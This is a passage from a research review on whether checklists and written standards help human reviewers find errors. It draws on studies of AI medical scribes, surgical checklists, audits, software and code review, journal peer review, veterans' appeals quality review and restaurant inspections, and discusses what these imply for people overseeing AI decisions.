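The researchers then had the AI reviewer re-examine 1,295 of the possible errors under a more lenient instruction, keeping the model, the evidence and all settings the same. The reviewer accepted 79.0% of them as errors (about 1,020), up from 9.3% (about 120). Changing the reviewer model had a smaller but still large effect. Under the strict instruction, one model flagged 28% of the sampled notes and another 55%.

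The AI reviewers' strictness kept out false alarms but also real errors. A physician on the research team, who didn't know the AI reviewers' verdicts, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings but also considered all nine of the rejected findings they judged to be genuine failures. The AI reviewers had rated all nine as important but rejected them because, for example, the wording followed a convention of medical notes or the mistake seemed immaterial. A clinician from outside the project judged a smaller sample, upholding all 12 accepted findings and considering all four rejected ones genuine.

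In signal detection terms, the instruction seems to have shifted the AI reviewer's threshold. The experiment can't show whether it also changed the reviewer's sensitivity (d′), because it used a pool of suspected errors, with no known set of correct statements for measuring false alarms. It also doesn't show how much the same instruction would affect human reviewers, who may follow it less literally.

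The one comparison with human reviewers is harder to interpret. Fox and colleagues cite a company's evaluation of its own scribe, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed three quarters of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged many harmless details. We can't tell which from the figures alone, because both the reviewer and the sensitivity of the method differed. In another company's study, the share of flagged content changed by a factor of nearly four depending on whether the researchers counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the consultation.

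Such figures are easier to interpret when reviewers score human work by the same standard. In a third company's evaluation, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI-written notes and in 20% of notes that physicians had written for the same consultations. Without the physicians' figure, the 31% would seem to reflect only the AI's unreliability.

If a benefits office told its caseworkers to send back only the refusals they couldn't defend, its error count would fall even if the AI system hadn't changed. To find out whether the system had improved or the standard had become more lenient, the office would have to review some of the old decisions under the new instructions.

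Omissions are particularly hard to catch because, unlike a false statement, a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note for the clinician to question. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in several earlier audits of AI-written notes, compared with 23% in Fox and colleagues' count. A checklist should help most with these errors, because an item such as "allergies recorded?" reminds the clinician to look for missing information. None of these audits tested whether clinicians catch more omissions with such a list.

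### Surgical checklists and the question of real use

The best-known medical checklist is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has operating teams stop at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites this result as evidence that checklists improve outcomes as well as reduce errors.

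Five years later, Urbach and colleagues examined 101 hospitals in the Canadian province of Ontario, which had required hospitals to report their use of surgical checklists. Using data on over 200,000 operations, they compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The data were compatible with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, but not with anything close to the halving seen in 2009.

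In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist had probably failed because teams weren't really using it. The evidence of almost complete compliance came from the hospitals' own reports. His objection is credible because, in the video study of gynaecological operations, the records listed many checks that the film didn't show.

But one could explain away any disappointing result by saying the checklist wasn't really used, and then no evidence could count against it. The two studies also differ in other ways. The 2009 hospitals had volunteered, received help introducing the checklist and knew researchers were watching. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, so other improvements at the time could account for some of the fall in deaths. Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

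Even if real use explains the difference, hospitals can't produce real use just by requiring the form. Ontario had such a requirement, and teams were reported to be meeting it. But Ontario's experience is only a partial test of checklists for reviewers, because a surgical team uses the list to coordinate its own work, not to decide whether to accept a machine's decision.

Researchers could test Leape's explanation by observing a sample of operations in every hospital and checking whether deaths fall more where teams work through the items aloud. For reviewers working at a screen, logging which documents they open would take less effort than observing them, and the log would be harder to fake than a tick. It would still overstate how much checking took place. The prescribing students followed false alerts nearly half the time even when the log recorded that they had opened the entry contradicting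 the alert.

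## Trials of checklists in auditing, software inspection and journal peer review

Researchers in auditing, software inspection and journal peer review have compared people who had a checklist with people who didn't, usually by assigning them at random. Research on AI oversight mostly lacks that comparison. However, humans produced all the work under review in these studies (company accounts, software specifications, computer code and scientific manuscripts), and no AI system had recommended an answer. The studies can therefore show whether a written standard helps people find errors, but not whether it protects them from automation bias.

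### Fraud checklists in auditing

An auditor examines a company's accounts and estimates the risk that its managers have falsified them. Audit firms often give their staff a list of warning signs, called red flags, such as rapid growth or managers who evade questions.

Pincus (1989) used two cases, one fraudulent and one honest, and gave only some of the auditors a red-flag questionnaire. Those who had it considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. The two groups did about equally well on the honest company, but the auditors without the questionnaire did better on the fraudulent one. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) cites this result and a later one as evidence that red-flag lists make auditors less effective at identifying fraud. If the questionnaire reduced correct detections but not false alarms, it made auditors worse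 at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones, not just more lenient. But the study used only one company of each kind, so some peculiarity of the fraud case could also explain the result.

In the later study, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors the case of a company that the US financial regulator had pursued for fraud. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and others had none. Some also had a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures for testing the accounts.

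Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned procedures that were less effective against this fraud than those planned without it, judged against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult one, but they didn't plan better procedures. A checklist that lowers the risk rating may therefore harm audits by discouraging auditors from asking for help.

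Every auditor in this experiment assessed a fraudulent company, so the checklist might have made them less worried about any company, fraudulent or not. The results for the honest company in Pincus's study are some evidence against that.

Neither study separately counted the risks that the list left out. *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (Seow, 2011) did examine such omissions, by comparing two versions of a computerised decision aid. The more restrictive version made users adapt how they worked to the program, and they became worse at identifying problems that the program didn't prompt. Every participant had an aid, so the experiment shows that a rigid aid distracts people more than a flexible one, but not that people do best with no aid. Still, it is the most direct evidence in any of these fields that a list can lower the hit rate on unlisted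 errors, which is the main danger in the coverage model.

One possible reason a list of warning signs can make a fraud look less alarming is that auditors also record the signs that are absent. Suppose a fraudulent company shows four of the 30 signs on a list. An auditor without the list would notice those four and worry, while an auditor with it would notice them and also write down 26 reassuring answers, most of which are weak evidence that the company is honest. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017) proposes another reason, for a different kind of audit checklist, which is that using a list induces "a less critical state of mind" even if the list has no bearing on the judgement.

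Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) argue in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing* that the experiments are evidence only against bad checklists, because the lists were generic and each auditor had to combine the answers by judgement. They recommend tailoring the list to the client and the task, and combining the answers with a formal model. For example, a formula could add four points for evasive managers, one for rapid growth and none for a reassuring answer, so that the 26 harmless answers would no longer obscure the four worrying ones.

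That is a reasonable reply to Asare and Wright, whose checklist followed the general risk categories of an auditing standard. But it is an interpretation of past research, not a test of better lists. A formula also can't add points for a sign that nobody listed.

Auditors may not use a checklist at all. White and Harding, in *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, had experienced auditors think aloud as they worked out the significant risks in a detailed case. Most ignored the available checklist, and a few went through it at the end as a final review. The study examined how auditors decide that they have seen enough. They can stop when they have completed a checklist, or they can build up a mental picture of the client and keep looking until nothing in it conflicts with experience. Auditors who relied more on the mental picture identified risks better,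 but they chose their own approach and tended to have more experience of the task, so they might have done better anyway. An incomplete checklist could do harm if reviewers stop at the last item when they would otherwise have kept looking.

Some kinds of written guidance have worked better in auditing. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, Simon found that auditors identified more fraud risks when they had to link red flags to what the managers were trying to achieve. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, experienced auditors judged chief executives' statements from conference calls. They were less accurate about fraudulent companies than about honest ones, unless the researchers had told them beforehand that negative emotion is a sign of deception. This one cue helped where long lists had not, perhaps because it was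 new to the auditors, whereas they already knew listed signs such as evasiveness in managers.

### Checklists and scenarios in software inspection

Software engineers have tested written guidance by a more concrete measure, the number of faults reviewers find in a document. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect requirements specifications, which describe what a program must do (*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*). Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*).

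Participants worked in teams of three. Each person spent up to two hours looking for faults, and the team then met to compile a joint list. One specification described a car's cruise control, and the other described a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant. The researchers knew of 26 faults in the first and 42 in the second, none of which they had planted.

Each team used one of three methods. Unguided reviewers had only a general classification of faults. Checklist reviewers also had detailed questions from industrial checklists, like "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the remaining teams, each member followed a different scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault. One member looked for data that the document described inconsistently, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

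| Method | Faults found by student teams | Faults found by professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 37% | 26% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

The checklist didn't help either group, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than with no guidance. In the water-level specification, their teams found about 10 of the 42 faults without guidance, 7 with the checklist and 18 with the scenarios. But each average for the professionals comes from only four inspections, so the harm from the checklist is much less certain than the lack of benefit.

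The scenarios did well even though, by the researchers' estimate, they covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. In the student experiment, Porter and colleagues found that scenario reviewers were no less effective than the others at finding faults outside their own scenario. Seow found the opposite with the restrictive decision aid. Perhaps a procedure that makes people read a document closely also exposes them to its other faults, whereas a program that controls what they look at doesn't.

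A reviewer can answer a checklist question from a general impression. Someone who has skimmed 31 pages can feel that the interfaces are clearly defined and move on. A scenario requires the reviewer to carry out a task. To check data for consistency, for example, the reviewer has to find each data object and compare its specification with its description elsewhere in the document, which exposes any contradiction between them. Porter and Votta similarly argue that checklists pose useful questions but give no concrete strategy for answering them.

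In the benefits office, "Income matches bank records?" is a passive item. An active version would be "List every deposit over £200 in the last three months and mark whether it counts as income." The caseworker who ticked the passive item without opening the records would have to open them to complete the active one, and she would find the insurance payout while making the list.

The scenario teams also divided the work, so the experiments don't prove that the active task was what helped. Three people with different scenarios look for different faults, whereas three with the same checklist may all find the same easy ones. The researchers intended both changes but didn't test them separately. They also had every team that started with scenarios use them again in its second inspection, so that its members couldn't carry the technique over to another method. This means they can't rule out that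 those teams were simply better.

Replications have been less favourable to scenarios. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) used the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios outperformed the other methods. Plain checklists have a mixed record too. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) had students look for planted defects in code and found no significant difference between checklist and unguided reviewers. Oladele and Adedayo, also testing students, found that checklist users caught more defects and raised half as many false alarms. That would be a real gain in sensitivity, but it is the exception among these studies.

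### Checklists in code review

Most developers no longer hold formal inspections. Instead, a colleague reads each proposed code change and leaves comments before it is merged. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) tested checklists in this setting in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*. They gave 70 developers three changes to review and assigned each developer to work unguided, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that led them through the review step by step.

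The guided checklist was associated with finding more defects in the small change. In one of the two large changes, the plain checklist was associated with finding more defects and finding them faster. Overall, the researchers saw no strong relationship between guidance and performance. Most participants were new to code review and found few defects whatever they used, so any differences would have been hard to detect. Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that in a complex task the guided checklist "limits the individual approach". A step-by-step procedure therefore isn't always better than a list of questions, and it may lead the reviewer away from the defect if it doesn't match how the parts of the code are connected.

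The researchers had expected guidance to help by reducing mental load, but developers who reported a higher load did better. This may be because finding defects takes effort and the others put in less. If so, a checklist may not make careful review easy.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist adds anything to simply telling people what to look for, which most checklist studies don't test. They recruited 150 people, mostly experienced developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, in which they had planted two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break.

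| What the reviewers received | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| An instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The instruction and a tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, whether or not they also had a checklist. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates.

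The researchers detected no benefit from the checklists, although both had an item for each flaw. The tailored list contained only items relevant to this code, so length and irrelevance can't explain its result. It resembles the kind of list that Boritz and Timoshenko recommend, except that nobody combined the answers by formula. Reviewers had to answer each item with yes, no or irrelevant, and saw a warning if they left any unanswered.

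With about 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. For MD5, the true effect of the tailored list, compared with the instruction alone, could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points worse to 28 points better. Most of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. The researchers counted only the planted flaws people found, not false alarms, so part of the instruction's effect may have been to make people readier to object.

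The reviewers' explanations show where a list can and can't help. One hadn't noticed what the program was writing to the log, but saw the item about it and "went back to check again". Others missed MD5 because they didn't know it was unsafe. An item that asks whether the code uses a secure algorithm doesn't help someone who believes that MD5 is secure. An item that named MD5 as insecure would have told them what they didn't know. The auditors similarly did better once they knew that negative emotion was a cue. A few developers read the list only after they had finished the review, or paid no attention to it.

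### Required answers and reminders in journal peer review

Scientific journals send manuscripts to outside researchers, partly to check whether important information is missing. For randomised trials, a reporting guideline called CONSORT lists what a paper should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and which main outcome they chose in advance.

*Accuracy in Detecting Inadequate Research Reporting by Early Career Peer Reviewers* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2019) tested COBPeer, an online tool that explains the most important CONSORT items and asks the reviewer whether the manuscript reports each one adequately. It also asks whether the authors changed their main outcome after planning the trial. For each of 119 manuscripts submitted to medical journals, a researcher who had never reviewed a randomised trial completed a short training module and then used the tool.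 Chauvin and colleagues compared the answers with what the journal's own reviewers had written, and judged both against the verdict of two specialists.

| | Journal's usual reviewers | Newcomers with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequately reported items flagged | 20% | 86% |
| Adequate items wrongly flagged | 23% | 39% |
| Changed main outcomes flagged | 11% | 61% |
| Unchanged main outcomes wrongly flagged | 2% | 23% |

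Newcomers with the tool caught over four times as many reporting failures as the journals' usual reviewers, but they also raised more false alarms. On the CONSORT items, the newcomers were much better at telling inadequate items from adequate ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4, while the usual reviewers' comments had no relation to which items were inadequate (d′ of about −0.1). On changed outcomes, d′ was about 1.0 for the newcomers and 0.8 for the usual reviewers, so most of the apparent improvement came from the newcomers being more willing to object.

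The comparison overstates the benefit of COBPeer, because nobody had asked the usual reviewers about these items. They commented on whatever seemed important, and may not have checked the items they didn't mention. Chauvin and colleagues also didn't assign people at random, and the newcomers had training as well as the tool. Some of the gain with COBPeer probably came from simply asking people about reporting, just as a plain instruction was enough to produce the whole detectable gain in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

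*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles* (Speich et al., 2023) tested a weaker intervention in two randomised trials with seven medical journals. For a random half of the manuscripts, reviewers received an email reminding them to check ten important items that authors often report badly. One trial covered articles reporting the results of randomised trials, and the other covered protocols, the plans that researchers publish before a trial.

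The reminders made no detectable difference. In published trial results, authors adequately reported 69% of the ten items when reviewers received the reminder and 67% when they didn't. In protocols, they adequately reported 46% in both groups.

A reviewer can ignore a reminder. If the report doesn't mention the sample size, the editor can't tell whether the reviewer checked it and was satisfied, or never looked. A required answer removes that ambiguity because the reviewer has to say whether the item is adequate, and someone else can later show that answer to be false. The question also appears when the reviewer needs to check the item, rather than in an email read days earlier.

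COBPeer measured reviewers' own answers, while Speich and colleagues measured the published articles, after editors had passed on the comments and authors had responded to them, so these studies don't establish that required answers work and reminders fail. Suppose that 40% of items are inadequate when a manuscript arrives, that a reminder raises the share of these that reviewers catch by 20 percentage points, and that authors fix half of what reviewers point out. The published articles would then improve by only 4 points. Speich and colleagues' results are compatible with an improvement of up to about 8 points, so the reminders may have helped reviewers noticeably without much effect on the articles.

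Requiring an answer to each checklist question ensures that reviewers consider it, but may not help if they lack the knowledge to answer. Braz and colleagues' reviewers had to answer in nearly the same way as COBPeer's users, yet did no better than reviewers given a plain instruction. COBPeer's users checked things like whether a paper states how patients were assigned to treatments, which a newcomer can settle by reading the methods section, especially with an explanation alongside. Braz and colleagues' reviewers had to judge things like whether a program handles passwords safely, which depends on knowledge they may not have had.

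| | Auditing | Software | Journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the standard | Lists of warning signs, standard procedures, computerised aids | Checklists, and scenarios with an active task | Reporting guideline, as required answers or as a reminder |
| Are the types of error known in advance? | Only partly, because fraudsters hide what they do | Mostly, though not where they will occur | Yes, the guideline lists them |
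| Effect on listed errors | Lower or less accurate ratings of fraud risk | Little or none from checklists; a gain from scenarios in two experiments out of three | A large gain with required answers; none detected with reminders |
| Effect on unlisted errors | Fewer found with a restrictive aid | No loss with scenarios in the student experiment | Not measured |

Checklists tend to help more in fields where errors are more predictable. They do best where someone can list in advance everything that might be missing, and worst where an opponent is trying to avoid detection. But the studies also differ in whom they tested, what they measured and how well they were designed, so predictability can't explain the whole pattern. The gaps in the data matter more for oversight than these differences. Nobody measured whether journal reviewers who worked through the CONSORT items became worse at noticing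 other problems, such as a trial using the wrong statistical test.

### From human work to AI outputs

Braz and colleagues' main result probably applies to AI oversight too, since telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for changes what they try to find, whether a person or an AI did the work. The instruction has to be specific. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI was sometimes wrong and still accepted many of its errors. Telling a caseworker to "check whether the system counted one-off payments as income" should help more than warning that "the system can make mistakes".

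Active tasks could be even more useful for reviewing AI outputs than human ones. A caseworker who has added up the deposits herself has a figure to compare with the system's, and a concrete reason to overrule it if the two differ. The participants who gave up their correct judgements of heart sounds had only an impression to rely on. However, nobody has tested scenarios on reviewers who see an AI's answer. Scenarios also take time, and an office that had one caseworker check the income and another the household would need two people for every refusal.

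The COBPeer result is harder to transfer. Its items mostly concern whether a paper contains certain information. When a human author forgets to describe how patients were assigned, the paper has a visible gap. A language model can fill the gap with something plausible, as the AI scribes did when they described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A reviewer who checks only whether the note records an examination would pass it. For AI outputs, an item has to require reviewers to check whether the statement matches the recording or the bank records. This takes longer, and Beck and colleagues' participants still struggled with this kind of check once a rule was involved, even with the source table in front of them.

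The auditing results may understate how much checklists help people review AI decisions. Managers who commit fraud know roughly what auditors look for and arrange the accounts to avoid detection, while an AI system that misreads a bank statement usually isn't trying to get past the caseworker's checklist. This difference shrinks if the supplier tunes the system against the same checklist, because the remaining errors are then more likely to be ones the checklist misses, even if nobody meant to hide them.

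Errors were also far more common in all of these studies than they would be in the output of most AI systems. The cruise-control specification had 26 known faults in 31 pages, and the 160 lines of code had two serious flaws. A caseworker who reviews a fairly accurate system may go through her checklist dozens of times before she finds an error, whereas participants in the code review experiment went through theirs once.

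## Administrative review: agency quality checks and records of overridden decisions

Government agencies check real decisions against written standards year-round, with ordinary workloads and error rates. Most of the useful evidence comes from agencies where people made the original decisions. Records of officials reviewing an algorithm's recommendations are more directly relevant but harder to interpret, because usually nobody has established which recommendations were wrong.

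### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

When the US Department of Veterans Affairs refuses a disability benefit, the veteran can appeal to the department's Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board's 90 or so judges each decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical file has thousands of pages. A veteran who loses can appeal again to an independent court. If the court finds fault, it usually sends the case back for the Board to redo (a remand), but occasionally it reverses the decision.

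For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for an extra check by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated this as a natural experiment. The attorneys read a random sample of drafts, so any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions should be due to the review. The researchers had internal data on nearly 600,000 cases, and one of them, David Ames, had run the office that did the reviews. They found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court found fault, and they call these estimates precise. In *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy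 Research, two of the researchers add that veterans were about as likely to appeal a decision the attorneys had called error-free as one that no attorney had read.

Part of the explanation is that the attorneys rarely objected. For over a decade the Board reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, so the attorneys found errors in only five to nine drafts out of 100. Veterans appealed about one decision in ten around 2000, according to *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. Suppose the attorneys flagged six drafts in 100, judges corrected all six, and the court would otherwise have remanded any that veterans appealed. At that appeal rate, the check would have prevented 0.6 remands per 100 decisions, out of perhaps seven or eight.

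With roughly 30,000 or more reviewed cases, the study could probably have detected even that small gain. So judges may often have ignored the memos, or the corrections may not have addressed the court's objections.

If a memo taught a judge to avoid a mistake in every later case, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would improve together, and comparing them would still show no difference. But the court's figures show little sign of general improvement. The court remanded or reversed about 67% of the Board decisions it ruled on in 1999 and 2000, and remanded over 80% of appealed cases, in part or in full, from 2019 to 2022. However, the two figures count cases differently, and the court may have become stricter between the two periods.

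Everyone who reviewed drafts in this study had a written standard, so we can't tell whether the attorneys would have done worse without one. The study does show that skilled reviewers can leave the quality of decisions unchanged even when they have a written standard and time set aside to use it.

### Which errors the attorneys counted

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony on GAO's later audit of the Board, describes the standard. The attorneys follow checklists but, out of respect for the judges' discretion, look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". A majority of the attorneys, and their chief, must agree that a suspected error fits the Board's written definition before they send the judge a memo. The definition covers mistakes in procedure, mistakes that could seriously affect the veteran's dealings with the Board, and mistakes of fact or law without which the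 outcome would have been manifestly different.

About three quarters of the court's reasons for remands are that the Board did not adequately explain its decision. Lawyers can nearly always debate whether an explanation is adequate, so a reviewer who is allowed to report only undebatable errors will let most inadequate explanations pass.

The Board's reviewers were already deferential in 2002, when GAO described a hypothetical case that the Board had supplied. A veteran claims to have injured his back during military service but gives the year as 1951 in one statement and 1953 in another. The judge finds him less credible because of the discrepancy. The quality reviewer thinks the discrepancy is insignificant but records no error because reasonable people could disagree. The Board therefore counts the decision as accurate, even though the veteran may lose his benefit because of the discrepancy.

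The accuracy rate also depended on which errors the Board counted. In 2001 its reviewers checked six areas, including format, which included grammar and spelling, and the Board reported 87% accuracy. At GAO's request, the Board recalculated the rate without format errors, and it rose to 92%.

GAO recommended counting only errors that would be likely to make the court reverse or remand a decision. That was reasonable, since a spelling mistake doesn't affect the outcome of a veteran's claim, and the Board agreed to count only substantive errors. But if the Board had followed GAO's advice fully, it would also have counted inadequate explanations, and the accuracy rate might have fallen well below 87%.

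In 2022 the Board reported 91.9% accuracy for appeals under its newer procedure, while the court was remanding about 80% of the decisions that reached it. Both figures could be right, because veterans take only 7,000 to 9,000 of the Board's roughly 100,000 decisions a year to the court, and they presumably choose those with the most obvious weaknesses. The court therefore remands about six of every 100 decisions the Board makes.

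Decisions that both the attorneys and the court examined are better evidence. Ho and Marcus report in the SIEPR article that the attorneys found defective reasoning in these decisions at one sixth of the court's rate. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had called error-free, the court reversed or remanded three quarters of them, which is close to its usual rate for appealed decisions. The attorneys' approval was therefore a very weak predictor of how the court would rule.

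The Board disputes that the court's remands are a fair reference answer. In its comments to GAO, it points out that most remands come from joint motions by the veteran's lawyers and the department, and that a clerk grants these motions without a judge examining the case. It also says that the court reverses outright only one or two dozen Board decisions a year. GAO replies that in a joint motion the department generally acknowledges an error or a need for more information.

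The Board has a point, because lawyers may agree to a remand simply to avoid a long dispute, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if the court had been wrong about half of the reasoning it called defective, the attorneys would have found at most a third of the rest.

### Why the programme lasted

Ho and colleagues argue that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". The attorneys were supposed to both correct errors and measure accuracy, and every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported to Congress. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. In *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, SIEPR's account of the study, Ames calls the rate "an essentially arbitrary number" and says the attorneys could have spent their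 time reducing errors.

The researchers used internal records and interviews as well as case data, and Ames had inside knowledge of the programme. Still, officials who cared only about judges' independence might have written the same lenient standard. The appeals data can't distinguish between these motives, and both may have played a part.

The Board could have avoided much of the conflict by keeping a separate record of disagreements that didn't affect the accuracy rate. In 2002 its reviewers wrote to judges when they thought a different decision was possible, but the Board didn't enter those notes in its database. The office that makes the department's initial decisions had just started recording such disagreements, without counting them as errors, to find out where its staff needed training. A benefits office could do the same by letting caseworkers mark a refusal as either "wrong" or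 "doubtful".

### From finding an error to correcting it

GAO's audit also found that the Board didn't know whether judges corrected the errors identified in the memos. Judges were free to ignore the memos. They asked for reconsideration of an alleged error only about once a month, which could mean that they usually agreed or usually didn't bother to object.

Even if judges had corrected every error the attorneys found, the check could have fixed only the drafts in the sample. In 2022 the attorneys reviewed 1,779 drafts under the newer procedure and found errors in 144. From this, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that procedure contained an error by the Board's own definition. The attorneys' memos could therefore have led judges to correct fewer than one in ten of the decisions with errors. To reduce the rest, the Board would have had to learn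 from the sample why judges were making these mistakes.

It had made little attempt to do so. From 2020 to 2022, 31% of the recorded errors were cases that judges had sent back to the initial decision-makers unnecessarily. Officials had theories about the cause but hadn't formally studied it, though the department assembled a team to do so in 2023. Decisions on matters outside the Board's authority fell from about 20% of errors to 4%, and officials didn't know why. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, and one official calculated the accuracy rate with no one checking the result.

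The Board has since made some changes, which GAO tracks on its page for *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). In December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure for calculating the rate, which it now calls the "quality assurance rate", and a second official must certify the figures. Judges now have ten days to state on each memo whether they will correct the error. The Board calculates a "compliance rate" from these answers, and officials reported in 2025 that this rate was high.

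That is better than keeping no record, but the compliance rate measures what judges say they have done or will do. It could be close to 100% while many errors remain, as could the completion rate for surgical teams' forms. The Board could check for this by comparing a few dozen memos with the decisions it then issued.

The Board rejected GAO's recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, arguing that it would be wrong to force consistency on independent judges. GAO replied that a study would not have to impose consistency. In a 2002 report, GAO had already suggested measuring consistency by giving the same hypothetical claims to many decision-makers and comparing their answers.

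### Food inspectors with and without a checklist

Restaurant inspections in Seattle and King County allow a comparison that the Board's data do not, between work with and without a checklist. Before 2005, inspectors recalled food code violations from memory. That year the health department revised the code and gave them a checklist for the more serious violations, about half of the total. They continued to recall the others from memory.

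In *Do Checklists Make a Difference*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) examined how often 37 inspectors cited 15 violations in 95,087 restaurant inspections between 2001 and 2009. The definitions of these violations stayed the same, but a revision moved some of them onto the checklist. The researchers compared the change in citations for those violations with the change for the rest, because if restaurants had become dirtier, for example, citations should have risen for both groups. The researchers also compared citations by the same inspectors at the same restaurants before and after the revision.

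The checklist had no appreciable effect on what inspectors cited, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate one. Making a particular violation more prominent had a large effect, even when its definition hadn't changed. Similarly, Braz and colleagues found that telling code reviewers what to look for helped them, but adding a checklist had no detectable further benefit.

An experienced inspector probably doesn't need a list to remember to check a fridge's temperature, but a list might help more with violations that inspectors rarely see. The study also counted citations without establishing which were correct, so it could have missed better accuracy if inspectors cited more real violations and fewer false ones.

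The county later tried having inspectors review each other's work. In a trial that Ho and Elias led and described in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019), a random half of the inspectors spent one day a week for four months visiting restaurants in pairs. Both members of a pair scored the restaurant independently, then compared results. In 60% of these inspections they disagreed about major items in the code, even though they had seen identical conditions and agreed on the risks to food. They mostly needed to settle how the code applied to what they had seen.

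The department used the disagreements to write new standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently, and trained inspectors to use them. When inspectors in the trial worked alone, they detected 17% to 19% more violations than the control group and became more consistent with one another. Ho and Elias told Stanford Lawyer that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

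The reluctant inspectors seem to have lowered their threshold for citing risks. Many of the extra citations were probably correct, since pairs of inspectors had often agreed about a risk that only one of them cited. However, no independent reference answer confirms this. The trial also combined written standards with training, discussion and observation by a colleague, so the standards may explain only part of the change.

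King County took disagreement between reviewers as a sign that its code needed clarifying, whereas the Board's attorneys dropped an objection if the point was debatable. In the benefits office, two caseworkers might disagree about whether an insurance payout counts as income. Under the Board's approach, neither would record an error if the AI system counted the payout, but under the county's, the office would settle the question and add the answer to its checklist.

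The county next began posting ratings at restaurants, based on their inspection results. Inspectors then cited fewer serious violations, but a separate team that observed food handling without reporting to the restaurants found no matching improvement in hygiene. The inspectors had apparently become more lenient because citations now affected the public ratings.

| What changed in King County | How researchers tested it | Effect on what inspectors cited |
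|---|---|---|
| Checklist instead of recall | Unchanged violations, before and after | None appreciable |
| More prominence for a violation | The same data | Pronounced |
| Paired visits, new written standards and training | Random half of inspectors | 17% to 19% more violations |
| Public ratings | Introduction in phases | Fewer serious violations |

In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) reviewed methods for improving officials' decisions. They found few rigorous studies, but judged that ongoing methods such as monitoring and peer review work better than audits and appeals after the fact. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Board's attorneys reviewed decisions before they went out and still made no difference. Ho also helped lead the Board study and all of the King County research, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

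### Software that checks the official's draft

At the US Social Security Administration (SSA), people decide disability claims at hearings and on appeal, and software checks their decisions. One program, Insight, analyses the text of a decision and other case data, alerts the official to possible quality problems, and provides reference information for that case (SSA, 2024). The official can then fix a problem before the decision goes to a colleague or the claimant. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) discuss the agency's use of such technology in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*.

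This arrangement avoids two weaknesses of the Board's programme. Software can check every draft, not just one in 20, and can alert the official while they are still working on the case. Checking also takes less work because the relevant reference material comes with the alert.

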